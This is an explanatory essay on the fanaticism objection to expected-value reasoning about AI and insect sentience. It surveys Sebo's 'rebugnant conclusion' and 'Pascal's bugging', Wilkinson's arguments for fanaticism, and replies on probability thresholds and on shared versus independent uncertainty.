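# The fanaticism objection to expected-value reasoning about AI sentience

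## How a tiny chance of sentience can outweigh everything else

The fanaticism objection is an argument against a common way of deciding how much moral weight to give beings that might have feelings. The method multiplies the chance that such a being can feel anything by the number of such beings and by how much each one stands to gain or lose. People can copy software cheaply, so the number of AI systems has no obvious limit, and a large enough number will make the product outweigh the combined interests of all living humans even if the chance of feeling is tiny. Critics call this conclusion fanatical and take it as a sign that something is wrong with the method.

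Sentience here means the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. It is narrower than consciousness, which the columnist Sigal Samuel, in Vox's *What’s more likely to be sentient* (2026), explains as simply having a subjective point of view on the world. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. A digital mind is an AI system or simulated brain that has, or might have, experiences. To find the expected value of an option, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results; expected-value theory is the view that the better option is the one with the higher expected value. For a population of possibly sentient beings the sum comes down to this:

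*expected welfare = probability of sentience × number of beings × welfare of each if sentient*

The formula looks harmless on a small scale. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, gave an example on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2023. A house is burning with an ordinary lobster at one end and a lobster made of silicon chips at the other, and there is time to save only one. Both might be sentient, but the flesh lobster is somewhat more likely to be, so Sebo would save that one. If the chances are 50% and 5%, however, ten silicon lobsters would count as much as the one flesh lobster, and eleven would outweigh it. The same weighting that favored the flesh lobster would then favor the silicon ones, and with enough of them it would do so at any probability above zero.

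### Fanaticism and Pascal's mugging

Fanaticism, in the technical sense, is the view that for every sure good of finite value v and every probability ε > 0, however small, there is a finite value V such that a chance ε of V, and otherwise nothing, is better than v. Expected-value theory implies fanaticism whenever value has no upper limit, because any V greater than v/ε is enough. For example, a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving just over a trillion lives is better than saving one life for certain. If no outcome can be worth more than B, the implication fails, because a chance ε of any outcome is worth at most εB, and any sure good worth more than that is better.

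The standard illustration is Pascal's mugging, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, introduced as a finite counterpart to Pascal's wager about God. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people (quoted in LessWrong's *Pascal's mugging* entry). The arrows denote repeated exponentiation, and 3^^3, with only two of them, is already 7,625,597,484,987. Yudkowsky (2007) observed in *Pascal's Mugging* that the size of a wager that takes only a few symbols to state can grow much faster than its probability shrinks. So even very strong disbelief does not obviously give refusing to pay the higher expected value.

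*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) retells the story as a dialogue in which the victim is Pascal himself. Pascal admits that his utility function has no upper bound and that 2,000 happy days are twice as good to him as 1,000. Given these admissions, the mugger can offer a reward large enough to outweigh Pascal's low credence that he will receive it, and Pascal hands over his wallet.

### Sebo's premises

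In *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, Sebo (2023) worked out what this sort of reasoning implies for insects, microbes and AI systems, assuming classical utilitarianism. That theory combines three claims. Hedonism says that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself, so the welfare of an ant and a human can be compared on a single scale. Totalism says that a world is better when it contains more pleasure and less pain in total, so large numbers of beings can make up for small amounts of welfare in each. Maximization says that an act is right only if it brings about the best total available, so bringing about that total is required.

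Sebo's other main premise is that nobody should assign a zero probability to sentience in insects, microbes or current AI systems, because nobody can at present rule it out. One obstacle is the problem of other minds, which is that each person has direct access only to their own. Theories of consciousness do not settle the matter either, because they disagree. Higher-order thought theories, which tie consciousness to having thoughts about one's own mental states, restrict it to some of these beings, while panpsychism holds that everything is conscious. Sebo also assumes that larger brains and longer lives tend to bring a greater capacity for welfare, so an insect counts for less than a human, and a microbe for much less than an insect.

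Fanaticism only requires people to assign sentience a probability above zero. Many who think microbe sentience is ridiculous would still hesitate to call it impossible.

Sebo assumes utilitarianism to keep the discussion manageable, not because he rejects its rivals. He thinks any theory with a duty to help others, or to avoid harming them, will face some version of the same problem. Judging by average rather than total welfare doesn't reliably restore human priority either. In the Vox interview he imagined a world where insects have the most welfare in total, a few advanced AIs have the most on average, and humans fall in between. Someone who goes by totals should then favour the insects, and someone who goes by averages should favour the AIs.

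### Large numbers, then minute chances

Sebo draws two conclusions from these premises, and it matters a good deal for the fanaticism objection that they are different.

The rebugnant conclusion adapts a puzzle from the philosopher Derek Parfit. The puzzle starts with a million people who each have a million units of pleasure. Two million people with 999,999 units each would have nearly twice as much pleasure in total, and many would call that an improvement. Each further step doubles the population and takes away one more unit per person, until a vast population has one unit each but far more pleasure in total than the first million people. Parfit used the name "repugnant conclusion" for the claim that this last population is best. Sebo's version replaces the barely happy people with ants, and concludes that if the ants would have more pleasure in total than the humans, bringing about the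 ants is better, all else equal.

In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a review essay on Sebo and others, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) put the number of insects at about 10^19 and suppose that each has a millionth of a human's capacity for pleasure and pain. Together, insects would then have the capacity of 10^13 humans, over a thousand times the actual human population. Even after multiplying by a one-in-ten chance that insects are sentient, their expected capacity is more than a hundred times that of all humans. Sebo's credence is higher, at 20 to 40%. Since these probabilities are well above 1%, someone who ignored every probability below 1% would still face the "rebugnant conclusion" that insects' welfare outweighs ours.

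Pascal's bugging, the second conclusion, also requires the chance of sentience to be minute. Sebo says the real test for utilitarians is beings with a greater than 0.000001% chance of being sentient (one in 100 million), rather than those with, say, a greater than 10% chance. If there are enough of them, expected-value theory can give them priority even though each is very unlikely to feel anything and would feel very little if it did. The EA Forum's *Pascal’s mugging* entry warns that people sometimes apply the mugging label to any case with high stakes, when it also requires very small probabilities.

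Sebo's candidate for a real case is the nematode, a microscopic worm with about 300 neurons. He cites an informal estimate of 10^23 to 10^24 neurons on Earth, with nematodes holding a large share, possibly the largest. Whether nematodes outweigh humanity depends heavily on the third term of the formula, each individual's capacity for welfare. Suppose, generously, that nematodes have all 10^24 neurons, that their chance of sentience is one in 100 million, and that welfare is proportional to neuron count (Sebo doubts it is that simple). Eight billion humans, with some 86 billion neurons each, then have roughly 70,000 times as much expected welfare as all nematodes. If each nematode instead has a hundredth of a human's capacity for welfare, nematodes outweigh humans by about forty to one. A huge population therefore outweighs humanity only if its size more than makes up for both the small probability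 of sentience and the small welfare of each member.

Assigning a value to that welfare term is also difficult. Brian Tomasik, in Reducing Suffering's *Bacteria, Plants, and Graded Sentience*, considers the same wager for the world's 10^30 or so bacteria and thinks it fails for reasons similar to the two-envelopes problem, a puzzle about averaging when the unit of measurement is uncertain. In an invented example, someone thinks it equally likely that an insect's welfare counts as much as a human's and that it counts a thousandth as much. In human units, an insect is worth about half a human on average. In insect units, a human is worth about 500 insects on average. The same beliefs therefore produce exchange rates that differ by a factor of about 250. Tomasik prefers to treat consciousness as a matter of degree and give bacteria a very small weight.

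This difficulty is smaller for some digital minds. If a detailed simulation of a human brain is sentient at all, its pleasures and pains are plausibly about as strong as ours, so nearly all the doubt is about whether it is sentient.

### Beings that may not exist, and beings that may not feel

Sebo observes that in a typical Pascal's mugging, the beings at stake would definitely be sentient but are very unlikely to exist. His example is an astronomically small chance of creating an astronomically large number of happy future people. The mugger in Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* makes this kind of case by appealing to research on existential risk and humanity's long-term potential. Microbes, by contrast, definitely exist but are very unlikely to be sentient, and the expected-value arithmetic works the same way for them.

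Pascal's bugging is harder to dismiss than Pascal's mugging in one respect. A natural reply to the mugger is that we should believe larger promises less, perhaps so much less that the expected value never grows. But the number of microbes doesn't depend on anyone's promise, and counting more of them gives no reason to think each one is less likely to be sentient. Likewise, running a billion times as many copies of a program doesn't make each copy less likely to be sentient.

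With future AI systems, we can doubt both whether they will exist and whether they will be sentient. Sebo describes a scenario in which humanity survives its present dangers and spreads beyond Earth. It could carry biological minds on space stations or terraformed planets, or it could build large, solar-powered networks of artificial minds capable of pleasure. He thinks the networks could plausibly support a much larger population with much better lives. Artificial minds might be less likely to be sentient than biological ones, or capable of less welfare, but Sebo argues that their numbers could more than make up for this. Someone deciding today has to multiply the value of these networks by the chance that they are ever built and by the chance that they would be sentient. If each chance is one in 10,000, the combined chance is one in 100 million.

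### A trillion systems

If a trillion AI systems each have a one-in-100-million chance of being sentient, the expected number of sentient systems is 10^12 × 10^-8, or 10,000. If each sentient system would have as much welfare at stake as a human, and the only way to protect the systems from harm is to let 5,000 people suffer the same harm, expected-value theory favours protecting the systems. Whether that verdict is fanatical depends on whether the systems' chances of sentience are independent. If they are, roughly 10,000 of the systems are almost certainly sentient, but if either all the systems are sentient or none are, then almost certainly none are.

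Uncertainty is separate when each system has its own independent chance of being sentient, like a trillion lottery tickets that each have their own draw. The number of sentient systems will then be very close to 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 100. A number below 9,500 or above 10,500 would be extremely unlikely, and the chance that none is sentient is around one in 10^4343. Nobody can tell which systems are sentient, but protecting them all almost certainly protects about 10,000 beings that can suffer. That choice is not fanatical, because it resembles a vaccine programme that will save a predictable number of people nobody can name in advance.

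The fanaticism objection is about the case where uncertainty is shared, meaning that either all the systems are sentient or none is. There is a one-in-100-million chance that all trillion can suffer, and a 99.999999% chance that 5,000 people suffer to protect machinery that feels nothing. The expected number of sentient systems is still 10,000, so expected-value theory ranks the options as before.

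For AI, most of the uncertainty looks shared across systems, because it mostly concerns which theory of consciousness is true. Seth (2026), in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, argues that consciousness is more likely a property of life than of computation. If that is right, it counts against every digital system. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue that current artificial neural networks are unlikely to host consciousness because of their architecture, and this doubt applies to a whole class of systems. If a trillion copies run the same program on the same kind of hardware, it is hard to see how a general theory could imply that only half of them are sentient.

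Some of the doubt is still independent between designs, because a theory might require a feature that one design has and another lacks. But if the trillion systems were divided equally among 1,000 designs, each with its own independent one-in-100-million chance of being sentient, the chance that any of them is sentient would rise only to about one in 100,000. It would take something like 100 million independently uncertain designs to make it more likely than not that at least one system is sentient.

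Acting on shared uncertainty is not fanatical in itself, either. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong imagine humans living modestly as janitors on a planet covered in server farms, which have a 1% chance of hosting a hundred trillion blissful AIs. The uncertainty here is most naturally read as shared. The result may well be repellent, but people already act on chances smaller than 1% when they insure their houses.

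### How far Sebo accepts the result

Sebo accepts both conclusions in theory, calling them "the kinds of bullets that utilitarians should be willing to bite". His main defence is that our reactions to them are poor evidence, because self-interest, speciesism, attachment to the status quo and insensitivity to large numbers would make the conclusions seem wrong to us even if they were right.

That defence is more convincing for the rebugnant conclusion than for Pascal's bugging. Discomfort with the rebugnant conclusion does seem to be largely about ants taking precedence over people. But people also balk at the original Pascal's mugging, where the supposed victims are human, so speciesism cannot explain that reaction. Insensitivity to large numbers might explain part of it, but people seem mainly to resist giving up something certain for a tiny chance of doing far more good. Sebo would need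 a separate argument that this resistance is a bias.

Sebo does mention ways to avoid this conclusion. One can give up hedonism, totalism or maximization, or reject what he calls the fanaticism of standard decision theory, meaning its demand that we consider every possibility, however unlikely. That is looser than the definition above, since a person can consider every possibility and still hold that value has an upper limit. Hayden Wilkinson has defended fanaticism, while other philosophers have proposed ignoring very small probabilities. Sebo would rather keep the theory and look for limits in practice, and he finds three.

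One possible reason to give insects and microbes lower priority is tractability. People know how to improve human lives but have little idea how to improve an insect's, let alone a microbe's. Many small animals have huge numbers of young, most of which die early, so it is unclear whether creating more of them adds pleasure on balance. Sebo argues that having no knowledge or power would be a reason to set microbes aside, but having very little just adds another small number to the multiplication, which may or may not change the answer.

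The next limit is indirect effects. Humanity's fate will probably determine how many sentient beings can exist in the far future and how well they live, so looking after humans now may be the best way to help everyone else later. The last limit is low expected welfare. The probabilities of sentience and the amounts of welfare may be so small that other populations still have more expected welfare in total, as humans did in the neuron-count version of the nematode case.

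Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong object that this makes human priority temporary and contingent on empirical facts. Sebo's text supports their objection. He calls the points about tractability and indirect effects "plausible but not decisive" and expects the tractability point to weaken as knowledge improves. Indirect effects protect humans as caretakers of a future that mostly belongs to others. He says the best future population will probably be either a much larger number of much smaller beings or a much smaller number of much larger ones, rather than an expanded population of beings like us.

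These limits look even weaker for digital minds. Engineers who understood what made a system sentient might be able to design it to feel pleasure, which nobody can do for nematodes, and they could choose how many copies to run. Low tractability and low expected welfare would then be limits only of current technology. Indirect effects would remain a limit the longest, but only while the systems needed people to look after them.

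A limit can be contingent and still be correct. If insects are in fact impossible to help, that is a good reason not to try. The contingency is a problem in a narrower case. Someone who objects to fanaticism thinks it would be a mistake to sacrifice 5,000 people for a one-in-100-million chance of sentience even if the systems were easy to help and helping them had no side effects, and Sebo's limits don't apply to that case. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong disagree about what follows. One is tempted to conclude that humanity does not deserve its usual priority, while the other would rather replace or qualify the principles that lead to that conclusion.

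Sebo's book *The Moral Circle* (2025) is gentler in tone and less openly utilitarian. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong say he stays neutral in it between weighting possible harms by their probability and a precautionary rule that treats possible harms as certain. Taken literally, the precautionary rule would be worse than Pascal's bugging, because it would count a trillion systems, each with a one-in-100-million chance of sentience, as a trillion sentient beings instead of 10,000. They doubt that he means it literally, and he does say that he can permissibly neglect many such risks, including those to the microbes in his own body, but they find his basis for saying so unclear.

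The book also makes more allowance for relationships. People may favour those they have bonds with, those they have harmed and those they are well placed to help. This could have been a more durable reason to prioritise humans, because bonds do not disappear when technology improves. But when Sebo applies the idea to humanity as a whole, he makes it depend on our species being at an early stage of development. He writes that if humans can one day devote most of their resources to nonhumans sustainably, they might have a duty to do so.

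In May 2026 he still distinguished theory from practice. He told Vox that the rebugnant conclusion is more plausible than it first appears, and that an ant is more likely to be sentient today than ChatGPT. He also described a future in which AI systems are complex and numerous enough to have the most welfare, both individually and in total, provided that their sentience is a realistic possibility. People with a range of reasonable views might then agree that the AIs merit priority, all else equal, though what to do all things considered would remain a further question. A realistic possibility is a much stricter condition than a one-in-100-million chance, and someone who rejects fanaticism altogether could accept everything he said about AI in that interview.

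## Wilkinson's case for accepting fanaticism

Most philosophers who accept fanatical verdicts do so because expected-value theory requires them to. Hayden Wilkinson, a philosopher then at the Australian National University, argues that people who reject expected-value theory should accept fanaticism too. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) begins with a donor who has $2,000 to give. One charity would spend it on bednets and would certainly prevent one death from malaria. The other researches computing with positronium, a form of matter that might run simulated human minds in the far future. The research will almost certainly fail, and the donor's chance of making it succeed could be as low as one in 10^100, but success would create infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson calls this choice Dyson's Wager, after the physicist Freeman Dyson, and thinks funding the research is better.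 His argument would work just as well with a large enough finite number of lives.

Wilkinson admits that his own intuition is against fanaticism, but he gives it little weight because people judge small probabilities badly. He cites studies in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one-in-a-million chance, and in which people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss. People can recognize these mistakes on reflection. Barrett (2024), in *In Defence of Moderation*, replies that opposition to fanaticism instead grows stronger with reflection.

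Wilkinson gives four arguments for accepting fanaticism. Like Sebo, he assumes totalism. He also assumes that betterness is transitive, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

### 1,833 small steps

The first argument comes from the philosopher Nick Beckstead. Its main premise, Minimal Trade-Offs, is that there is some small proportional cut in probability that a large enough increase in value can always offset, whatever the starting probability and value.

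Suppose one option rescues 5,000 digital minds that are certain to be sentient. A second rescues 50,000 systems with a 99% chance that all of them are sentient and a 1% chance that none is. The second looks better. A third rescues 500,000 systems with a 98.01% chance, and looks better again. Each further step multiplies the number of systems by ten and the probability by 0.99. After 1,833 steps, the probability is just below one in 100 million. If every step is an improvement, transitivity implies that the last option is better than the first, and further steps would extend the result to any probability above zero.

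A critic can accept every step and reject transitivity instead. The critic then prefers each option to the one before it, but prefers the first option to the last.

Otherwise the critic has to reject Minimal Trade-Offs, and where the chain breaks depends on their reason for rejecting it. Someone who ignores probabilities below one in 10,000, as the naturalist Buffon suggested in 1777, stops at step 917. Someone who caps value stops much sooner, at step 8 if value rises in proportion to the number of minds rescued, up to a cap of ten billion. This critic has to say that a 93% chance of rescuing 50 billion sentient minds is better than a 92% chance of rescuing any larger number. Both probabilities are large, so this is a strange way to avoid being moved by tiny ones.

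Wilkinson concedes that rejecting Minimal Trade-Offs may seem only a minor drawback, and that the breaking point might be vague. Barrett bases his reply on that vagueness. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet a few grains are not a heap. Likewise, a 1% cut never seems to turn a probability worth considering into a negligible one, but some probabilities may still be negligible. This seems to me a good reply to the first argument, which Wilkinson considers the least compelling of the four.

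The chain also doesn't show that a trillion systems with a one-in-100-million chance of sentience outweigh 5,000 people. Fanaticism requires only that *some* finite number of systems be large enough, and this chain ends with about 5 × 10^1836 of them. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, describes a rule from the philosopher Lara Buchak under which a cautious person squares the probability of winning before multiplying it by the prize. One in 100 million then counts as one in 10^16, so the trillion systems count for a ten-thousandth of one sentient being. This person would rescue the 5,000 people but is still a fanatic, because 10^20 such systems would outweigh them.

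Kowalczyk's *Saving Fanaticism* offers an argument that would close this gap for rescues. A captain can either save the one inhabitant of a small island for certain or try for a large island with four inhabitants, which he has a one-in-three chance of reaching. Suppose nobody knows who is on which island, and each of the five people is equally likely to be the one who is alone. Each person then has a 3/15 chance of survival if the captain heads for the small island and a 4/15 chance if he heads for the large one, so trying for the large island is better. Kowalczyk argues that it can't matter who is where, so trying for the large island is also better when the captain knows. The reasoning works for any numbers, provided that the riskier trip saves more people in expectation.

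The island example is harder to apply to doubtful sentience. The people on the large island exist even if a storm kills them, but if a trillion AI systems feel nothing, there is nobody whose chances the captain could compare.

### Scale or sensitivity

Wilkinson's second argument uses a principle called Scale Independence. If one gamble is at least as good as another, it should remain so when every outcome in both becomes *k* times as valuable. He defends this principle by arguing that one more life adds the same value no matter how many others there are.

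A critic might refuse to give up 5,000 people for a one-in-100-million chance of rescuing sentient systems, however many there were. If this critic would give up one person for the same chance of rescuing some enormous number of systems, N, then multiplying both numbers by 5,000 produces a choice between 5,000 people and the same chance of rescuing 5,000 × N systems. The critic refuses that trade, which violates Scale Independence.

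Suppose instead that the critic would not give up even a moment of one person's comfort. A one-in-100-million chance of anything is then no better than the smallest certain benefit. Wilkinson shows that between that probability and certainty there must be two probabilities, as close together as we like, such that no benefit at the lower one, however large, is better than any benefit at the higher one, however small. A chance of sparing one system a second's discomfort would then be at least as good as a very slightly lower chance of rescuing 10^(10^10) systems from torture. Views that ignore tiny probabilities tend to have this extreme sensitivity to small differences in probability, while views that cap value violate Scale Independence.

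Wilkinson adds that nobody can estimate probabilities precisely enough to apply such a view. This is a serious difficulty for AI sentience, where reasonable estimates may differ by orders of magnitude, but it affects anyone who calculates with those estimates, including expected-value theorists. For them, a trillion systems outweigh 5,000 people if the probability of sentience is one in 100 million, but not if it is one in a billion.

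Correcting for errors in probability estimates doesn't eliminate fanaticism. Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, models someone who expects a mugger's chance of honesty to be around 10^-16 and knows that their estimates are unreliable. They should divide an estimate of 10^-12 by 225 and raise an estimate of 10^-20. These corrections change how large a reward has to be to justify accepting the mugger's offer, but some finite reward is still large enough.

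### Ancient Egypt and the Indus Valley

The third argument adapts an old objection to the view that average welfare determines how good the world is. On that view, whether it is good to create a person today could depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Wilkinson argues that people who reject fanaticism face a similar problem.

They can avoid its worst form by accepting Background Independence, which says that adding the same value to every outcome of two options never changes their ranking. Views that cap value usually violate it, because the more happiness there has already been, the closer the world is to the cap and the less another trillion happy minds can add.

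Accepting Background Independence is not enough, however, because being *uncertain* about Egypt can still change the ranking. This follows from Stochastic Dominance, which says that two gambles are equally good if they offer the same chances of equally good outcomes, and that improving an outcome without changing the probabilities makes a gamble better. Barrett gives an example with five equally likely states of the world:

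| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe option | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Background | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Safe option + background | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Gamble + background | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Both options can produce totals of 1, 2, 3 and 4, each with the same probability. The remaining possible total is 5 for the safe option and 1,000 for the gamble, so Stochastic Dominance favours the gamble. Someone who preferred the safe option before considering the background now has to choose the gamble, although neither choice affects the background.

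With 100 million states, the same construction applies to the trillion AI systems. If the background rises in steps of 5,000 lives, the best total from saving the 5,000 people is 500 billion, and the best total from protecting the systems is a trillion. In Barrett's example, the background is lowest exactly when the gamble succeeds. Wilkinson's version replaces that coincidence with very wide uncertainty and a high chance of extreme values. For this case, a suitable curve would have a width of at least 500 billion lives.

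Uncertainty about ancient Egypt can't plausibly be that wide, but uncertainty about the rest of the universe might be. Wilkinson reports the philosopher Christian Tarsney's argument in *Exceeding Expectations* (2020) that reasonable uncertainty about the number of inhabited planets is wide enough in many cases, including some with probabilities as low as one in a billion. If Tarsney is right, some people who reject fanaticism will still have to make choices that look fanatical. Doubts about insect sentience could widen the uncertainty further, since insects might together have the welfare capacity of trillions of humans.

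The fourth argument moves the uncertainty to the Bronze Age Indus Valley civilisation, about which archaeologists still have much to learn. Suppose years of digging could settle exactly how much value its history contained. Whatever the answer, a critic who accepts Background Independence would then rank the gamble no higher than the safe option. Before the digging, however, Stochastic Dominance requires the same critic to rank the gamble higher. The critic knows in advance what the research will lead them to conclude but can't adopt that conclusion now, which Wilkinson considers the most absurd consequence of all.

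### Fanatics have the same problems

These last two arguments lose much of their force because fanatics face similar problems. Barrett draws here on Jeffrey Sanford Russell's *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2023), which shows that if value has no limit, Stochastic Dominance conflicts with ignoring the background whether or not one is a fanatic.

The conflict involves the St. Petersburg gamble, in which a coin is tossed until it lands heads. The gamble pays 2 lives if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third and so on. Its expected value is infinite, because each of the infinitely many possible results contributes one life. Two versions of the gamble could depend on the same spinner. The first pays 2 lives if the spinner lands left, and otherwise pays 4, 8, 16 or more depending on the coin. The second swaps left and right. Both offer the same chances of the same results,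 so they are equally good.

Adding the first version to itself gives a gamble that pays 4, 8, 16 and so on, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Adding the first version to the second gives a gamble that pays 6, 10, 18 and so on, with the same probabilities. Adding the same gamble to two equally good gambles has therefore made one better than the other.

Fanatics can reply that they have this trouble only when there are infinitely many possible results. That gives them some advantage, since a choice between 5,000 people and a trillion systems needn't involve any infinities. But Barrett points out that we can't be certain that distant events have only finitely many possible values, and a principle that works only when we are certain of this will hardly ever let us ignore what happened in Egypt when making decisions. Kowalczyk quotes Russell's suspicion that such restrictions might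 show "there is something wrong about the underlying ideas", and answers that betterness may be indeterminate in infinite cases, and that every reasonable way of making it precise could still support fanaticism.

Fanatics also face their own version of the Indus Valley problem. Under modest further assumptions, they must rate a St. Petersburg gamble above every result it could produce, since every result is finite. Suppose a fanatic holds such a gamble and pays a small fee to swap it for a slightly better one. After learning what the new gamble paid, the fanatic will pay any finite price to get the original gamble back. Barrett concludes that this inconsistency is worse than those he finds in moderate views.

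Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas present the dispute as a paradox in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2023). One can be fanatical, refuse some very favourable trade-offs, or give up transitivity, and each choice has bad consequences. Capping value, for example, can lead to a worse verdict than fanaticism. Barrett describes someone who is almost certain that the world contains ten billion people, but allows a one-in-10^18 chance that they are alone in it. If ten billion lives are close enough to the cap, this person should prefer adding one life if they are alone to adding 10^60 lives if they are not. Beckstead and Thomas don't say which consequence we should accept. Bottomley and Williamson's *On the Offense against Fanaticism* (2024) continued the dispute in *Ethics*, which had published Wilkinson's paper.

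Infinite value causes a further problem, which may be the most damaging one in the case of AI sentience. Given the same modest assumptions, fanaticism implies that any chance of infinite value is better than any finite good. Someone choosing between 5,000 people and a trillion AI systems would first have to ask which choice made an infinitely valuable future even slightly more likely. Unless the chances were exactly equal, neither the people nor the systems would affect the decision, however many there were. Baker notes that more refined ways of representing infinity let us compare infinite options but still allow them to outweigh finite ones. He adds that the search for infinite stakes would lead us into comparative religion and mysticism.

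Dismissing infinite value as impossible requires a credence of exactly zero. Sebo can hardly assign that credence, because his argument for counting microbes and AI systems depends on refusing to assign zero to things we can't rule out. Fanaticism therefore gives little support to the finite calculation that first made the AI systems seem so important. This would not trouble Wilkinson, who explicitly accepts that a tiny chance of infinite value is better than a modest finite gain.

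### Between fanaticism and its opposite

Rejecting fanaticism does not commit anyone to the opposite view, that we *must* sometimes choose the sure good however large the alternative. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues against a general version of that opposite view. His argument works with three equally likely states, if we pretend for simplicity that one in three is a tiny probability:

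| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each step down the table adds 1 to every state and then takes 4 away from one of them. Someone who always prefers a sure gain of 1 to a "tiny" chance of 4 will prefer B to A, C to B and D to C. But A gives 4 for certain and D gives only 3, so these preferences form a loop. A threshold of one in 100 million would also produce a loop, though it would take about 100 million steps. The argument assumes only that preferences should not go in circles, that a certainty of a better outcome beats a certainty of a worse one, and that any outcome could be improved. It doesn't need Background Independence or Scale Independence.

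Tarsney suggests that people who dislike fanaticism should hold that rationality requires neither preference. They could then leave some options unranked and usually choose the sure good, as long as their choices over time never completed the loop. In the case of the trillion systems, this would permit saving the 5,000 people without requiring it. Tarsney says the only reason he has given to prefer this position to fanaticism is how counterintuitive fanaticism is.

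### When the doubt is about sentience

Wilkinson's example is mainly about whether the simulated lives will ever exist. He assumes that they would matter as much as human lives if someone implemented them properly, and adds that his argument works as long as this is possible. He can therefore include doubts about sentience in the overall probability.

Stochastic Dominance supports treating doubt about whether systems are sentient the same way as doubt about whether they will exist. In one case, a trillion systems exist and have a one-in-100-million chance of being sentient. In the other, a trillion systems would certainly be sentient but have a one-in-100-million chance of existing. If protecting sentient systems would do equal good in both cases, the two cases offer the same chances of equally valuable outcomes. Anyone who treats the cases differently has to reject Stochastic Dominance or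 deny that doubt about sentience is an ordinary probability.

In the unpublished draft *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek proposes a distinction that might justify treating some improbable outcomes differently from others. He contrasts a mugger who promises to save lives by magic with a warlord who will release medicine if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Both outcomes are very unlikely, but only the snow fits our best understanding of the world. Kaczmarek thinks we may ignore outcomes that occur only on theories we scarcely believe. By the same reasoning, we could ignore a trillion systems that are sentient only on a theory of consciousness we find incredible.

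This would cover shared uncertainty about sentience, but also unlikely populations whose existence depends on an implausible theory of physics, so the distinction is not really between existence and sentience. The distinction also gives no reason to ignore AI systems if the theory that makes them sentient is a serious contender.

Another proposal is to ignore whatever we know to be false, even if our credence in it is slightly above zero. Baker grants that we may know Pascal's mugger is lying, but argues that we can't know that every moral theory with enormous stakes is false. Two theories may agree about which acts are right and why, and differ only in how much is at stake, so we have little except intuition to help us choose between them. Theories of consciousness seem closer to this case than to the mugger's story because of the problem of other minds. Many people would still say they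 know a pocket calculator feels nothing, but that claim is harder to defend for a detailed simulation of a brain.

Baker also shows why capping value may fail for someone who is unsure about ethics. Suppose someone is 99% confident that value has a cap and 1% confident that it has no limit. If they weight moral theories by probability, as they weight facts, the uncapped theory can still dominate once the population is about a hundred times larger. Baker takes this as evidence against weighting moral theories that way, and mentions the alternative of following whichever theory we find most credible. Doing the same with theories of consciousness would stop a one-in-100-million chance of sentience from dominating our decisions. But someone 60% confident in a theory on which AI systems feel nothing would also have to ignore a 40% chance that these systems suffer.

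## Ignoring very small probabilities

Many people would say that a one-in-100-million chance of sentience is too small to bother with, however many AI systems there are. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, defends the general rule that people should treat very small probabilities as zero when making decisions, whatever the stakes. He calls this Nicolausian discounting, after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed it in 1714. Other philosophers call it probability discounting.

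Monton argues that people who maximize expected value will very probably end up poor and close to death for no good reason. They would pay any finite price to play the St. Petersburg game, although the version with money prizes pays $4 or less three times out of four. They would also hand their savings to Pascal's mugger.

The usual defence of expected value appeals to the long run. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, explains that over enough gambles the average result will almost certainly be close to the expected value, but that this depends on which gambles come up. The defence is no help when the gambles share the same uncertainty about AI sentience. Suppose someone sacrifices 5,000 people for a one-in-100-million chance that a trillion systems are sentient, and later faces the same choice about the same kind of system. Both outcomes depend on whether that kind of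 system is sentient. If it isn't, every such sacrifice is wasted, and the average never approaches the expected value.

### Where to put the threshold

Buffon based his threshold of one in 10,000 on mortality tables. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* explains, he noticed that a healthy man of 56 does not worry about dying in the next 24 hours, although the odds against it were only 10,189 to 1. Condorcet, another eighteenth-century thinker, chose one in 144,768 because it was the difference between a 47-year-old's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's, which he thought nobody would worry about. Monton's threshold is far lower, at about one in 2 quadrillion, which is roughly the chance that a fair coin lands tails 51 times in a row.

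The verdict in Sebo's case depends on which threshold is used. One in 100 million is below Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds, so on their views no number of such systems could outweigh even one person. But it is 20 million times Monton's threshold, so someone who used his would still sacrifice 5,000 people for the trillion systems, as an expected-value theorist would.

Monton replies to the charge of arbitrariness that the threshold is subjective within reason, so there is no single correct number. Kosonen thinks this may be acceptable for a person's own preferences but is less acceptable in ethics, where the question is which option is better. A gambler can decide for herself which risks to her savings are worth thinking about, but it is harder to believe that a decision-maker's personal threshold determines whether 5,000 people should suffer.

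A lower threshold also excludes fewer of the objectionable gambles. Kosonen credits Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas with the point that no threshold excludes all of them and nothing else. Monton's rule would still favour slightly more than 10^19 systems over 5,000 people at a probability of exactly one in 2 quadrillion, and that trade hardly seems less fanatical than one at a slightly lower probability.

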